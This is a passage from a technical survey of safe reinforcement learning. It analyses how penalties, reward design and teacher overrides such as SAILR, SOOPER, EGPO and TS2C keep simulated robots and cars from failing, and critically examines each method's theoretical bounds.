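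Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a much smaller penalty for environments without chance. They assume that once a failure has become inevitable, it follows within $H$ steps. A reckless student can then collect at most $H$ more rewards before the penalty begins. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and $H = 10$, their formula gives a penalty of 0.106 points per step for ever, or about 10.6 points in total. They outline an extension to environments with chance in an appendix, but did not test it. For the risky stride, the same reasoning gives a penalty of 9 points per step for ever, which again adds up to 900.

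Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible whatever the rewards for the task are. They consider tasks that always end and have no discounting, and arrive at

$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{K}.$$

The *diameter* $D$ is the longest average time any policy takes to finish the task. The *controllability* $K$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of finishing safely. It is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 when the outcome is mostly luck. With rewards between 0 and 1, a diameter of 100 steps and a controllability of 0.1, the penalty is 1,000, close to the figure for the stride.

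A teacher rarely knows $D$ or $K$, so in ROSARL the student estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values it has predicted so far. This requires no model of the dynamics and no penalty chosen by the designer, but it does not prevent the student's first failures.

Setting a very large penalty as a precaution has drawbacks too. In a small grid world with lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that large penalties slowed learning and small ones made the final policy less safe. A large penalty also punishes risks that the student cannot avoid. If walking always carries a risk of one fall in 1,000 steps, a penalty of 900 lowers the student's reward by an average of 0.9 points per step, and it may prefer to stand still. Some learning algorithms cannot use such large numbers. The one that Saunders and colleagues used for Space Invaders reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty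 for a catastrophe could be no larger than the reward for a single good move.

Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the student already knows about the penalty. A beginner learns of it only by falling, which takes ten strides on average if each stride carries a 10 percent risk. Thomas and colleagues partly avoid this problem by letting the student practise in a learned model of the dynamics, where it receives the penalty for imagined failures. In simulated tasks with walking and running robots, their method led to fewer real failures than several methods without a model. Some real failures still occurred because the student had to collect its first data with random actions.

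An override also lets the student receive the penalty without failing, and it makes a much smaller penalty sufficient. If the teacher replaces the stride with a cautious step, the student ends up exactly where the cautious step would have taken it, minus the penalty. As long as the student could have chosen the cautious step itself, any negative reward, even −0.1, makes attempting the stride the worse choice. SAILR, a later method, also penalises the actions that it overrides. But the small penalty works only while the teacher is there. If the teacher leaves and the student keeps learning, the stride may turn out to be worth a 10 percent risk.

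### Rewards for a student with unknown preferences

The penalty of 900 is so high because it has to work for every possible reward. A teacher could instead try to find out what the student wants. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) gives the example of a child who walks home from school and likes to stop at the park. The parents want the child to come straight home. They cannot force the child to do so, but they can offer a limited number of treats along the way.

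The student has its own reward $R$, the teacher has a different reward $G$, and the teacher adds an incentive $\Delta(s)$ to each state. If $V_G^{\pi}$ and $V_\Delta^{\pi}$ are the expected discounted totals of $G$ and $\Delta$ under policy $\pi$, the teacher has to solve

$$\max_{\Delta}\; V_G^{\pi}(s_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \text{ is optimal for } R+\Delta,\quad V_\Delta^{\pi}(s_0) \le D_{\max},\quad 0 \le \Delta(s) \le \Delta_{\max}.$$

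The second condition sets a budget for how much reward the teacher can give, and the third rules out punishments. The teacher can still discourage the student from entering a state by rewarding all the other states, but those rewards use up the budget.

Zhang and Parkes prove that the problem is NP-hard even when the teacher knows $R$, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, in which someone has to choose the most valuable set of items that does not exceed a weight limit. The student passes the items one by one and dislikes carrying them, so the teacher has to offer an incentive in proportion to the weight of each item the student takes. The best use of the teacher's incentive budget is therefore to get the student to take the set of items that solves the knapsack problem. The difficulty lies in choosing which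 behaviour to encourage. If the teacher knows $R$ and has already chosen a policy, it can find the incentives with a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly, as Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) showed in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*.

When $R$ is unknown, watching the student is not enough. A child who goes to the park every day might value it a little more than a snack at home or ten times as much, and the parents would see the same behaviour. Zhang and Parkes therefore let the teacher experiment:

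1. The teacher picks a reward function that fits everything the student has done so far.
2. It works out incentives that would lead a student with this reward to behave better than any policy seen yet, and offers them.
3. If the student does something else, the teacher rules out that reward function and others close to it. If the student behaves as predicted, the teacher keeps these incentives as the best so far.
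4. The teacher stops when no remaining reward function would allow a noticeable improvement.

The procedure always ends after a finite number of rounds. In simulated versions of the walk home with up to 16 states, the best way of choosing guesses needed fewer than seven rounds on average. Computation time was a greater obstacle, since a single problem with 20 states took four to seven minutes on a computer of the time.

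The teacher in this method needs to know the dynamics and see the student's complete policy after each offer. The method also assumes that the student plans perfectly and does not act differently to get better offers later. A wrong guess is harmless if the student only spends another afternoon in the park, but if the unwanted behaviour is a crash, each failed round could cause one.

### Rewards for a student that is only nearly optimal

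Real students seldom find the best policy. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, assume only that the student's policy scores within a margin $\epsilon$ of the best, and they want every policy within that margin to be admissible. The teacher marks some actions as inadmissible in certain states, such as a step onto the edge of a cliff. A policy is admissible if it never takes such an action in a state it visits.

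Let $\bar R$ be the original reward, $R$ the teacher's new one, and $\rho^{\pi,\bar R}$ the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ under the original reward, multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The teacher's problem is

$$\min_{R}\,\max_{\pi}\; \lVert \bar R - R \rVert_2 - \lambda\,\rho^{\pi,\bar R} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{OPT}^{\epsilon}(R) \subseteq \Pi^{\text{adm}},\quad \pi \in \mathrm{OPT}^{\epsilon}(R).$$

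$\mathrm{OPT}^{\epsilon}(R)$ is the set of policies within $\epsilon$ of the best under the new reward, and $\Pi^{\text{adm}}$ is the set of admissible policies. The first condition requires every nearly optimal policy to be admissible. The first term of the objective measures how much the teacher has changed the reward, the second measures how well the student does the original task, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The teacher cannot tell which nearly optimal policy the student will choose, so it takes the maximum over $\pi$ to plan for the one that does the task worst.

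Banihashem and colleagues prove that even a rough solution is NP-hard to find. Their result already holds for $\lambda = 0$, when the teacher only wants to change the reward as little as possible. For any constant $p$ between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish cases in which a change of size $\xi$ is enough from cases that need more than

$$\xi\,\sqrt{(|S|\cdot|A|)^{1-p}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For small $p$, this factor is close to the square root of the number of state-action pairs, or about 20 for 100 states with four actions each. The source of the difficulty is that there can be exponentially many admissible policies, and the teacher would have to find the one that is cheapest to encourage.

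A teacher that knows which actions are inadmissible can easily find a safe reward by attaching a huge penalty to all of them. The theorem concerns the harder problem of making the reward safe with only a small change. A small change matters if the teacher pays for the incentives, or if a large change would slow the student down.

The problem is easy when the student's actions don't affect the next state, because the teacher can treat each state separately. It raises the reward of the best admissible action and lowers any other rewards that are too high, until the admissible action leads by $\epsilon/\mu(s)$, where $\mu(s)$ is the share of time the student spends in that state. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a state that takes up 1 percent of the student's time, the gap has to be 10 points. As with the risky stride, a rare danger needs a larger penalty, in this case because a careless student loses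 little by making a mistake in a state it rarely visits.

For the general case, Banihashem and colleagues developed a search that starts from the best admissible policy, forbids one of that policy's actions at a time, and checks whether the resulting policy offers a better balance of cost and performance. They tried it on three small maps. On the cliff map, the search kept the best admissible policy, a longer path to the goal that avoids the edge. A simpler method chose a policy that stepped back and forth between the starting square and the one below it, which was safe but never reached the goal. On another map, the student preferred to walk on grass that the teacher wanted to protect. The search steered it towards a different goal, because that took a smaller change of reward than leading it round the grass to its preferred goal.

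This approach requires less of the student than Zhang and Parkes's does, but more of the teacher, who has to know the original reward as well as the dynamics. Both papers describe a student that has finished planning. Banihashem and colleagues assume that it computes its policy in advance from a model the teacher provides, and Zhang and Parkes leave students that learn by trial and error to future work. Neither method limits what a student may do before it understands the new rewards.

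## SAILR: overriding and penalising actions, with a guarantee

HIRL combined overrides with a penalty, but it had no bound on how many catastrophes the Blocker would miss, and the Blocker could never be removed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces SAILR (Safe Advantage-based Intervention for Learning policies with Reinforcement), an algorithm that also combines the two but has proven bounds on the student's failure rate, both under the teacher and once the teacher is gone.

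The teacher in SAILR is a program with a backup policy, such as braking, and an estimate of how risky each action is. It must be able to identify unsafe states, but it doesn't need information about the student's reward, policy or learning algorithm. The backup policy doesn't have to perform the task well.

### One override, step by step

Let $\mu$ be the backup policy. The teacher's estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$ is the probability that the student will fail if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the backup policy controls it from then on. $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ is the same probability if the backup policy takes over immediately. The difference between them is the extra risk of letting the student have its way once:

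$$\bar A(s,a) = \bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu).$$

This is an advantage like the one for rewards, except that a positive value is now bad. With a threshold $\eta \ge 0$, training proceeds as follows:

1. The student proposes an action $a$.
2. If $\bar A(s,a) \le \eta$, the action goes ahead and the student records its reward as usual.
3. If $\bar A(s,a) > \eta$, the backup policy acts instead. The student records that it proposed $a$, received a reward of −1 and reached the end of the episode.
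4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, with no constraints and no Lagrange multipliers, improves the policy from these records.
5. The teacher can also use the new data to improve its risk estimate.

Suppose the humanoid on its treadmill is leaning slightly, and the backup policy would fail to save it in 2 percent of cases. A long stride has an estimated risk of 9 percent, and a short one 4 percent. With a threshold of 0.05, the teacher overrides any action that adds more than 5 percentage points to the backup policy's risk. It therefore overrides the long stride, which adds 7 points, and allows the short one, which adds 2.

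After an override the robot is still on the treadmill and the backup policy steadies it, but none of this enters the student's record. The student is in effect training in a different environment, in which every forbidden action leads to a dead end $s_\dagger$ with no further reward. If $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of state-action pairs that the teacher overrides, the reward and dynamics of this *absorbing surrogate problem* are

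$$\tilde r(s,a) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } (s,a) \in \mathcal{I},\\ 0 & \text{if } s = s_\dagger,\\ r(s,a) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \tilde P(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} \mathbf{1}[s' = s_\dagger] & \text{if } (s,a) \in \mathcal{I} \text{ or } s = s_\dagger,\\ P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a student can earn at most 100 points. When the teacher steps in, the student receives a penalty of 1 and also forfeits everything it could have earned in the rest of the episode, which for a good student is far more than 1 point.

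Like an override, a real failure ends the student's rewards, but without the extra −1. In the surrogate problem, the student therefore scores one point higher by failing than by proposing an action the teacher overrides. This does no harm if the teacher recognises every dangerous action, but if the teacher misses one, the student's only reason to avoid it is the loss of later rewards.

### Why the threshold applies to relative risk

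SAILR compares an action's estimated risk with that of the backup policy, not with a fixed limit. Suppose the humanoid has tilted so far that the backup policy would fail in 60 percent of cases, while an unusual sideways stride would fail in 55 percent. SAILR allows the stride because it lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. A simpler teacher that overrides every action with an estimated risk above, say, 10 percent would block the stride and use the riskier backup policy instead. Where the backup policy is useless, SAILR stops overriding the student, who is then free to try other actions.

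There is also a mathematical reason. Let $\bar V^{\pi}(d_0)$ be the probability of failure when policy $\pi$ runs from the starting states $d_0$, and let $\pi'$ be the student's policy together with the teacher's overrides. If the risk estimates are exact, then

$$\bar V^{\pi'}(d_0) = \bar V^{\mu}(d_0) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \bar A(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The supervised student's risk is the backup policy's risk plus the extra risk of each action taken. With $\eta = 0$, the teacher blocks every action with positive extra risk, so the supervised student is at least as safe as the backup policy, whatever the student proposes. The backup policy only has to be safe from the starting states, whereas in CISR every reset has to work wherever it is triggered.

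Under a relative rule, small permitted increases in risk can add up. Once the student has raised its risk from 2 to 4 percent, the teacher compares the next action with 4 percent instead of 2. A limit on absolute risk, such as the one in *RECREG*, stops this drift when the risk reaches the limit. SAILR has to use a very low threshold to prevent it.

### When an intervention rule is admissible

In practice the risk estimates are not exact, so Wagener and colleagues define how wrong they may be. An intervention rule, consisting of $\bar Q$, $\mu$ and $\eta$, is *$\sigma$-admissible* if for every safe state $s$ and every action $a$

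$$0 \le \bar Q(s,a) \le \gamma \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar Q(s,a) + \sigma \;\ge\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\bar Q(s',\mu)\big],$$

where $\bar Q$ equals 1 once the student has failed. With $\sigma = 0$, the rule is simply *admissible*.

The second condition compares the teacher's risk estimate with its estimate one step later. Suppose the teacher puts the risk of a stride at 2 percent, but after such strides it puts the risk at 5 percent on average. The first estimate was too low by about 3 percentage points, so the slack $\sigma$ must be at least 0.03. An estimate that is too high everywhere can still be admissible with $\sigma = 0$, but it weakens the bounds because they also include the estimated risk of the backup policy.

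A designer can construct such a rule in several ways. The exact failure risk of any existing controller is admissible. With several controllers, the designer can take the lowest of their risk estimates for each action, and the resulting slack is no larger than the largest slack among those estimates. Planning $k$ steps ahead with exact dynamics multiplies the slack by $\gamma^k$, although with $\gamma = 0.99$ it takes 69 steps to halve it. The ideal backup policy is the safest one possible. Among all the rules that achieve the best possible safety with a threshold of zero, the rule based on this policy gives the student the most room to explore.

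A learned estimate that is close to an admissible one is admissible with some slack. If the two never differ by more than $\delta$, the slack grows by at most $(1+\gamma)\delta$, or nearly $2\delta$, because the estimate could be too low for the current action and too high one step later.

### Theorem 2: safety while the student is learning

For a $\sigma$-admissible rule and any student policy,

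$$\bar V^{\pi'}(d_0) \;\le\; \bar Q(d_0,\mu) + \frac{\min\{\sigma+\eta,\; 2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the student's failure probability under the teacher. On the right, $\bar Q(d_0,\mu)$ is the teacher's estimate of how often the backup policy would fail if it acted alone from the start. In the fraction, $\eta$ is the most extra risk the student may add at each step, and $\sigma$ is the most by which the teacher may underestimate the risk. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ adds these amounts up over a discounted episode, which is equivalent to 100 steps at a discount factor of 0.99. The student's policy does not appear on the right, so the bound holds for beginners and experts alike.

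The division by $1-\gamma$ makes the bound very demanding. A probability is never more than 1, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the theorem is informative only if $\sigma + \eta$ is below 0.01. Even with a threshold of zero, this leaves room for an error of only about 0.005 in the risk estimate. The proof contains a slightly stronger bound, which never exceeds 1 but isn't much more useful once the slack is large. For a backup policy with an estimated risk of 1 percent, the two bounds are:

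| Slack plus threshold | Error in the risk estimate that uses it up, if $\eta = 0$ | Bound in the theorem | Bound in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 11% | 10% |
| 0.005 | 0.0025 | 51% | 34% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | over 100% | about 50% |
| 0.08 | 0.04 | over 100% | 89% |

To keep the added risk to one percentage point, the teacher would have to estimate every risk to within 0.005 percentage points. Nobody could check that a neural network is this accurate over all the states of a real robot. The theorem is more useful for showing that safety during training depends on the backup policy, the threshold and the accuracy of the estimate.

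Discounting also makes later failures count less, because $\bar V$ weights a failure at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a fall at step 500 counts as less than 0.7 percent of a fall, so a student that fell at step 500 of every episode would satisfy a limit of 1 percent. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 would increase the weight of that fall to 61 percent, but the theorem would then be informative only if the slack and threshold together stayed below 0.001.

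### Theorem 1: the finished student

After training, the teacher leaves and the student runs alone. Let $\hat\pi$ be its policy, and suppose that its expected return in the surrogate problem is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If $B$ is the upper bound from Theorem 2, then for any other policy $\pi^*$,

$$V^{\hat\pi}(d_0) \;\ge\; V^{\pi^*}(d_0) - \varepsilon - \frac{2\,P_{\mathcal G}(\pi^*)}{1-\gamma},$$

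$$\bar V^{\hat\pi}(d_0) \;\le\; B + \varepsilon.$$

The first inequality concerns the return. If we take $\pi^*$ to be the best policy that respects the safety limit, $P_{\mathcal G}(\pi^*)$ is the probability that the teacher would override it during an episode, with late overrides again counting less. The student cannot learn what lies beyond an override, because its records stop there.

If the teacher would override the best policy in 1 percent of episodes, the stated bound on the loss is 2 out of 100 units of return. The proof gives a tighter bound of about 1 unit, as expected. The teacher makes no difference in 99 percent of episodes, and in the rest the student can lose at most 100 units of later reward and incur one unit of penalty. But if the best route runs along a ledge and the teacher blocks it half the time, the stated bound is 100 units, so it guarantees nothing. More practice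 does not help then unless the teacher also improves its risk estimate.

The second inequality concerns safety, and the reasoning behind it resembles that behind CISR's first proposition. If the student fails alone without proposing an action from $\mathcal{I}$, it would have failed under the teacher too, and Theorem 2 already covers such failures. In all other failed episodes, the student proposes an action from $\mathcal{I}$. Each such proposal loses the student a point in the surrogate problem, so a student within $\varepsilon$ of the best return makes one with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

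However, $\varepsilon$ is an amount of return in one inequality and a probability in the other. If a perfect score is 100, a student that falls one unit short of the best return in the surrogate problem has learned the task very well. But $\varepsilon = 1$ adds 100 percentage points to the failure bound, which makes the bound useless. To keep the increase to one point, the student would have to come within 0.01 units of the optimum, and hardly any deep learning algorithm can guarantee that.

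A larger penalty eases this problem. For a penalty of size $|\tilde R|$, the last term of the failure bound becomes $\varepsilon/|\tilde R|$, and the factor in front of $P_{\mathcal G}(\pi^*)$ becomes $|\tilde R| + 1/(1-\gamma)$. With a penalty of 100, a student one unit short of the optimum adds one percentage point to this bound. If the teacher would override the best policy in 1 percent of episodes, the possible loss of return rises only from about 1 unit to 2. In theory this is a good trade-off, but large penalties also make the student's estimates of its return noisier and learning less stable.

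### At least one permitted action

The safety bound in Theorem 1 depends on every state having at least one action that is exempt from overrides. Wagener and colleagues call an intervention set with this property *partial*. With a partial set, any negative penalty is enough to make the best student in the surrogate problem avoid overrides completely, since it can always choose an exempt action.

In an appendix, Wagener and colleagues show what can go wrong without it. From the starting state, the student can make a safe move that earns nothing or a dangerous move that earns 1 point and leads to a state whose only action ends in failure. The teacher intervenes in that state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the dangerous move is worth $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$ points in the surrogate problem, more than the safe move, so the best student always makes it. The student is safe while the teacher is there to intervene,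 but fails in every episode once the teacher is gone.

A penalty above 1.01 would deter the student in this example, where the only way out disappears one step before the override. Discounting shrinks a later penalty, so if the way out disappears 100 steps before the override, the penalty has to be above 2.7, and with 500 steps it has to be above 150. The required penalty keeps growing with the number of steps, so no fixed penalty is large enough for every environment.

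SAILR's own rule avoids the trap by intervening earlier. In the doomed state, the backup policy is no safer than the student's action, so the extra risk is zero and the teacher does not intervene. The teacher intervenes at the starting state, where the dangerous move is much riskier than the backup policy's action. In every state, the action with the lowest estimated risk is no riskier than the backup policy, so with $\eta \ge 0$ the student can always choose it without being overridden.

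This argument assumes that the student can take the same actions as the backup policy. If the teacher uses a kill switch or a crane, the student may have no safe action in a state where the teacher can still save it. Wagener and colleagues must then also assume that the student has an acceptable alternative whenever the teacher would override it.

### Two simulated robots

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. They compared it with CPO, which is designed to keep each new policy within the cost limit, with a Lagrangian method, and with a version of that method that also uses a learned critic to filter out actions predicted to be unsafe. SAILR used PPO, a standard unconstrained learning algorithm.

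The simpler robot is a point that earns reward for moving fast along a circle of radius 5, but it has to stay within 2.5 units of a centre line, so most of the circle is out of bounds. Its backup policy is to brake, and at top speed it needs 2 units to stop, in a strip only 5 units wide. The teacher estimated risk either with neural networks or by simulating the braking. One version of the simulation assumed half the robot's true mass, so it predicted half the true stopping distance.

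All three versions had fewer training failures than the other methods, and their students were safer and earned more reward after training. This was partly because the teachers measured risk with a cost that starts to rise half a unit before the boundary, rather than with the plain probability of failure. With the plain probability, only the teacher with a correct simulation produced students that were safe in training and performed well afterwards. The teacher whose simulation had the wrong mass then allowed many more failures, and its students learned less reliably.

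Wagener and colleagues prepared the neural networks by training them on 10 million examples of what happened when the backup policy took over, spread evenly over the possible positions, speeds and actions. The student trained for only about 2 million steps. A simulator can easily start the robot at full speed next to the boundary, but on a real machine many of these examples would be crashes. The count of training failures does not include them.

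The other robot was a half-cheetah, a simulated two-dimensional runner with two legs. It earned reward for speed, and one part of its body had to stay at a height between 0.4 and 1. One of the teachers used an exact model to predict one step ahead, and ended the episode if the height was about to leave a slightly narrower range. Its students never failed during training but were consistently unsafe afterwards.

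The likely reason is that, by the time the next step would take the body out of range, there may be no action left that keeps it in range, and the student has learned to run into such states because the teacher always ended the episode there. The effect of the penalties supports this explanation. This teacher's students learned to be safe only with fairly large penalties, while any penalty above zero was enough for the students of another teacher that planned 16 steps ahead.

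The planning teacher's students were safe after training, even when the teacher assumed the wrong mass for the robot. All versions of SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer failures during training than the other methods, and their students' returns after training were similar to those under CPO. The planning required a lot of computation, with each run taking 24 hours on a server with 64 processor cores. When Wagener and colleagues increased the penalty, students became safer, and did so sooner, but their final return fell, consistent with the bounds.

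The theorems do not explain how well these students did. Theorem 2 stops being informative above a threshold of 0.01, but the teacher with neural networks used 0.08 and the planning teacher used 0.2. The only evidence that SAILR works with such thresholds comes from the two simulations.

### The criticism of CISR

Wagener and colleagues describe CISR as the closest earlier work, but object that it still relies on algorithms for CMDPs, does not specify how to construct the interventions, and offers no guarantee of how well the trained student will perform the task. They argue that SAILR achieves CISR's goal using ordinary reinforcement learning.

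SAILR is right that algorithms for CMDPs are harder to run, but CISR has a reason to use one. Its teacher intervenes in certain states whatever the student does, so the student has no permitted action there. A fixed penalty might then fail to deter the student, as in the example with two moves. CISR instead limits the number of rescues directly, which also works when the teacher rescues the student in a way the student could never copy, such as by picking it up.

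The objection about construction is also fair, and CISR's reviewers had raised it before. SAILR's recipes are an improvement for a designer who already has a controller that can brake or stabilise the machine. But they require risk estimates for every state and action, instead of the local knowledge of hazards that CISR requires. In the experiments, these estimates came from a dynamics model or from millions of trials, and a small error in either can be enough to lose the guarantee.

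Unlike CISR, SAILR has a bound on lost return. It has no curriculum like CISR's, although its teacher may improve its risk estimate during training. Wagener and colleagues did not include CISR in their experiments, so there is no direct evidence about which works better on the same task.

### Later criticism and a successor

Daneshmand and colleagues, whose recovery controller reduced falls in walking robots, also regard SAILR as the closest work to theirs. They criticise it for training the student on a mixture of its own actions and the backup policy's without correcting for the difference. This criticism does not match the method as Wagener and colleagues define it, because the student's record ends with its own rejected proposal and contains none of the backup policy's actions. SAILR does discard everything that happens after the override, so a student that needs help ten steps into each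 episode has only ten steps per episode to learn from, even if the backup policy quickly returns it to safety.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) points out that SAILR's performance guarantee is only useful if overrides become rare, and that Wagener and colleagues do not give formal conditions under which they will. An overcautious teacher can keep the student away from the best route for ever, as with the blocked ledge. The paper's own algorithm, SOOPER, also ends the student's episode at an override, but differs from SAILR in three ways.

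The teacher in SOOPER uses an absolute budget. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a cautious forecast of the cost if the student takes the action and the backup policy then takes over. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, the teacher allows the action if the forecast is 5 but not if it is 7, ignoring discounting. Small increases in risk can therefore no longer add up unnoticed.

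SOOPER also removes the need to choose a fixed penalty. When the teacher steps in, the student instead receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the backup policy will earn from there. If the estimate is 40 points, the student learns to avoid the handover only if it can earn more than 40 by continuing safely itself.

Finally, the teacher's forecasts improve in SOOPER, which learns a dynamics model with uncertainty estimates and gives the student a bonus for going where uncertainty is high. As the uncertainty shrinks, the teacher blocks fewer harmless actions. Wendl and colleagues prove that the constraint holds with high probability in every episode and that the average shortfall from the best safe policy goes to zero. Unlike SAILR's guarantee, theirs requires smooth dynamics with known limits on how fast they change, and a backup policy that in every state incurs no more cost than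 the best safe policy would.

In five simulated tasks where the backup policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics, SOOPER met the safety constraint throughout and performed at least as well as any other method that did so. The comparison included SAILR. Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, choosing an action 60 times a second. The car met the constraint throughout training and by the end earned about twice the reward of its backup policy.

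SOOPER's guarantee covers the student only together with its backup policy. Its student can treat a handover as a reasonable way to finish an episode, because it receives whatever reward the backup policy collects. SAILR always penalises a handover, so its student learns to act without one. SOOPER is the better fit for a race car that can carry its backup policy on board, while a robot whose teacher is a crane in the laboratory needs training like SAILR's.

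## Intervening with a teacher that is imperfect at the task

SAILR's backup policy only has to keep the student out of danger. If the teacher can also do the task, the student can use the teacher's overrides as demonstrations. But a teacher that is only moderately good at the task may override an action that is better than its own.

### Overriding every disagreement

In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) trained simulated cars with EGPO, a method that treats disagreement between the teacher and the student as a warning sign. The car carries out the student's action only if the teacher would have chosen it with at least a certain probability. Otherwise the teacher drives. The method doesn't require anyone to define danger in advance, but it does require a teacher that drives well.

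Peng and colleagues' teacher completed 86 percent of its test drives, with 1.26 collisions per drive. After training, the student driving on its own completed about the same share, 85 percent, but had only 0.56 collisions per drive. When they used weaker teachers, which completed 60 and 30 percent of their drives, the students earned less reward and training became more dangerous.

*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a car behind a slow vehicle. The student tries to overtake, but the teacher's policy is to follow. If the teacher overrides every disagreement, the car stays behind the slow vehicle and the student never learns the value of overtaking.

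### Judging an action by its consequences

Their own method, TS2C (Teacher-Student Shared Control), lets the student deviate as long as the teacher does not expect to lose much by it. Let $\pi_t$ be the teacher's policy and $\pi_s$ the student's. In Xue and colleagues' version of the rule based on disagreement, the teacher takes over in state $s$ if

$$\sum_{a} \pi_t(a \mid s)\,\log \pi_s(a \mid s) \;<\; \varepsilon.$$

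Under the rule they propose instead, it takes over if

$$V^{\pi_t}(s) \;-\; \sum_{a} \pi_s(a \mid s)\,Q^{\pi_t}(s,a) \;>\; \varepsilon.$$

Here $V^{\pi_t}$ and $Q^{\pi_t}$ are the value and action value of the teacher's policy. SAILR's rule has a similar form but uses the probability of failure instead of the return.

The two rules can disagree in both directions. In the following made-up example, the threshold is −1 for the action-based rule and 1.2 for the value-based one:

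| | Slow vehicle ahead | Vehicle ahead brakes hard |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's choice | Follows 95%, overtakes 5% | Always brakes |
| Student's choice | Follows 10%, overtakes 90% | Brakes 97%, accelerates 3% |
| Teacher's estimated return | 60 for following, 62 for overtaking | 60 for braking, −40 for accelerating |
| Action-based rule | −2.19, so the teacher overrides | −0.03, so the student continues |
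| Value-based rule | −1.7, so the student continues | 3, so the teacher overrides |

The value-based rule lets the student overtake, and it also reacts to a rare but disastrous mistake that the action-based rule overlooks.

However, the rule averages over all the actions the student might take in a state. If the student accelerated with a probability of 1 percent instead of 3, the expected loss would be 1 point, below the threshold. The teacher would then leave the student in control even when the student chose to accelerate. SAILR avoids this by checking the action the student proposes.

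The values are also calculated as if the teacher takes over after one step. If the student can drive through a narrow gap but the teacher cannot, entering the gap has a low value, and the teacher overrides the student. This is sensible for safety, since the teacher may have to rescue the car from there. But it means that the student can surpass its teacher only through moves that would lose little reward if the teacher took over afterward.

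### What the bounds guarantee

Let $\pi_b$ be the mixture of student and teacher that drives during training. For the value-based rule,

$$J(\pi_b) \;\ge\; J(\pi_t) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof adds up the expected loss at each step, as SAILR's does for risk, and this loss is at most $\varepsilon$. In the main text, Xue and colleagues multiply the last term by $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the rate of intervention weighted by how much the two policies differ. Their appendix states the theorem without this factor, and the per-step argument supports only the appendix version.

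The theorem assumes that the teacher's values are exact, but not that the teacher is good at the task. Its bound is also loose. With the settings in the driving experiments, $\varepsilon = 1.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the mixture's discounted return may be up to 120 points lower than the teacher's. For comparison, Peng and colleagues' teacher earned about 392 points per drive in the same simulator without discounting, and its discounted return would be much lower.

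For the action-based rule, Xue and colleagues prove a limit in both directions:

$$\big|J(\pi_b) - J(\pi_t)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\beta)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{H-\varepsilon},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $H$ is the average entropy of the teacher's policy, a measure of how varied its choices are. They take the upper limit as a sign that an imperfect teacher holds the mixture back. But if rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, no policy can earn more than $100\,R_{\max}$ when $\gamma = 0.99$, while the factor $\sqrt{2}/(1-\gamma)^2$ is already about 14,000. The limit therefore excludes nothing unless the rest of the expression is tiny. The evidence that this rule holds students back has to come from experiments.

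Xue and colleagues also argue that the value-based rule has the better guarantee because its bound contains $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. This comparison depends on the units, because the value-based threshold is an amount of return, and returns grow with $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the teacher tolerates a fixed percentage loss of return at each step, the advantage disappears.

For safety, they subtract a cost $c$ from the reward with a weight $\eta$, so the teacher judges actions by $r - \eta c$. If $C(\pi)$ is the expected discounted cost of a policy, the bound on return then gives

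$$C(\pi_b) \;\le\; C(\pi_t) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\eta(1-\gamma)} + \frac{J(\pi_b)-J(\pi_t)}{\eta}.$$

The last term allows more crashes as the mixture's return rises above the teacher's. Suppose a crash counts as 10 points, the threshold is 0.01 and the mixture earns 50 points more than the teacher. The bound then allows 5.1 more crashes than the teacher would have, and the higher return accounts for 5 of them. Counting a crash as 1,000 points would reduce the allowance to about 0.05 crashes, but an error of 0.001 in the estimated probability of a crash would then shift the value by one point.

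The safety bound depends on the teacher's own performance, since its first term is $C(\pi_t)$, although the paper's abstract claims that the guarantee does not. If the teacher crashes twice per drive, the bound cannot guarantee fewer than two crashes per drive unless the mixture earns less reward than the teacher.

All these bounds apply to the mixture that drives during training. An appendix bounds how much worse the student alone can be than the mixture, but this bound also contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ and is too loose to show that the student is ready to drive unsupervised.

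### When the value estimate is wrong

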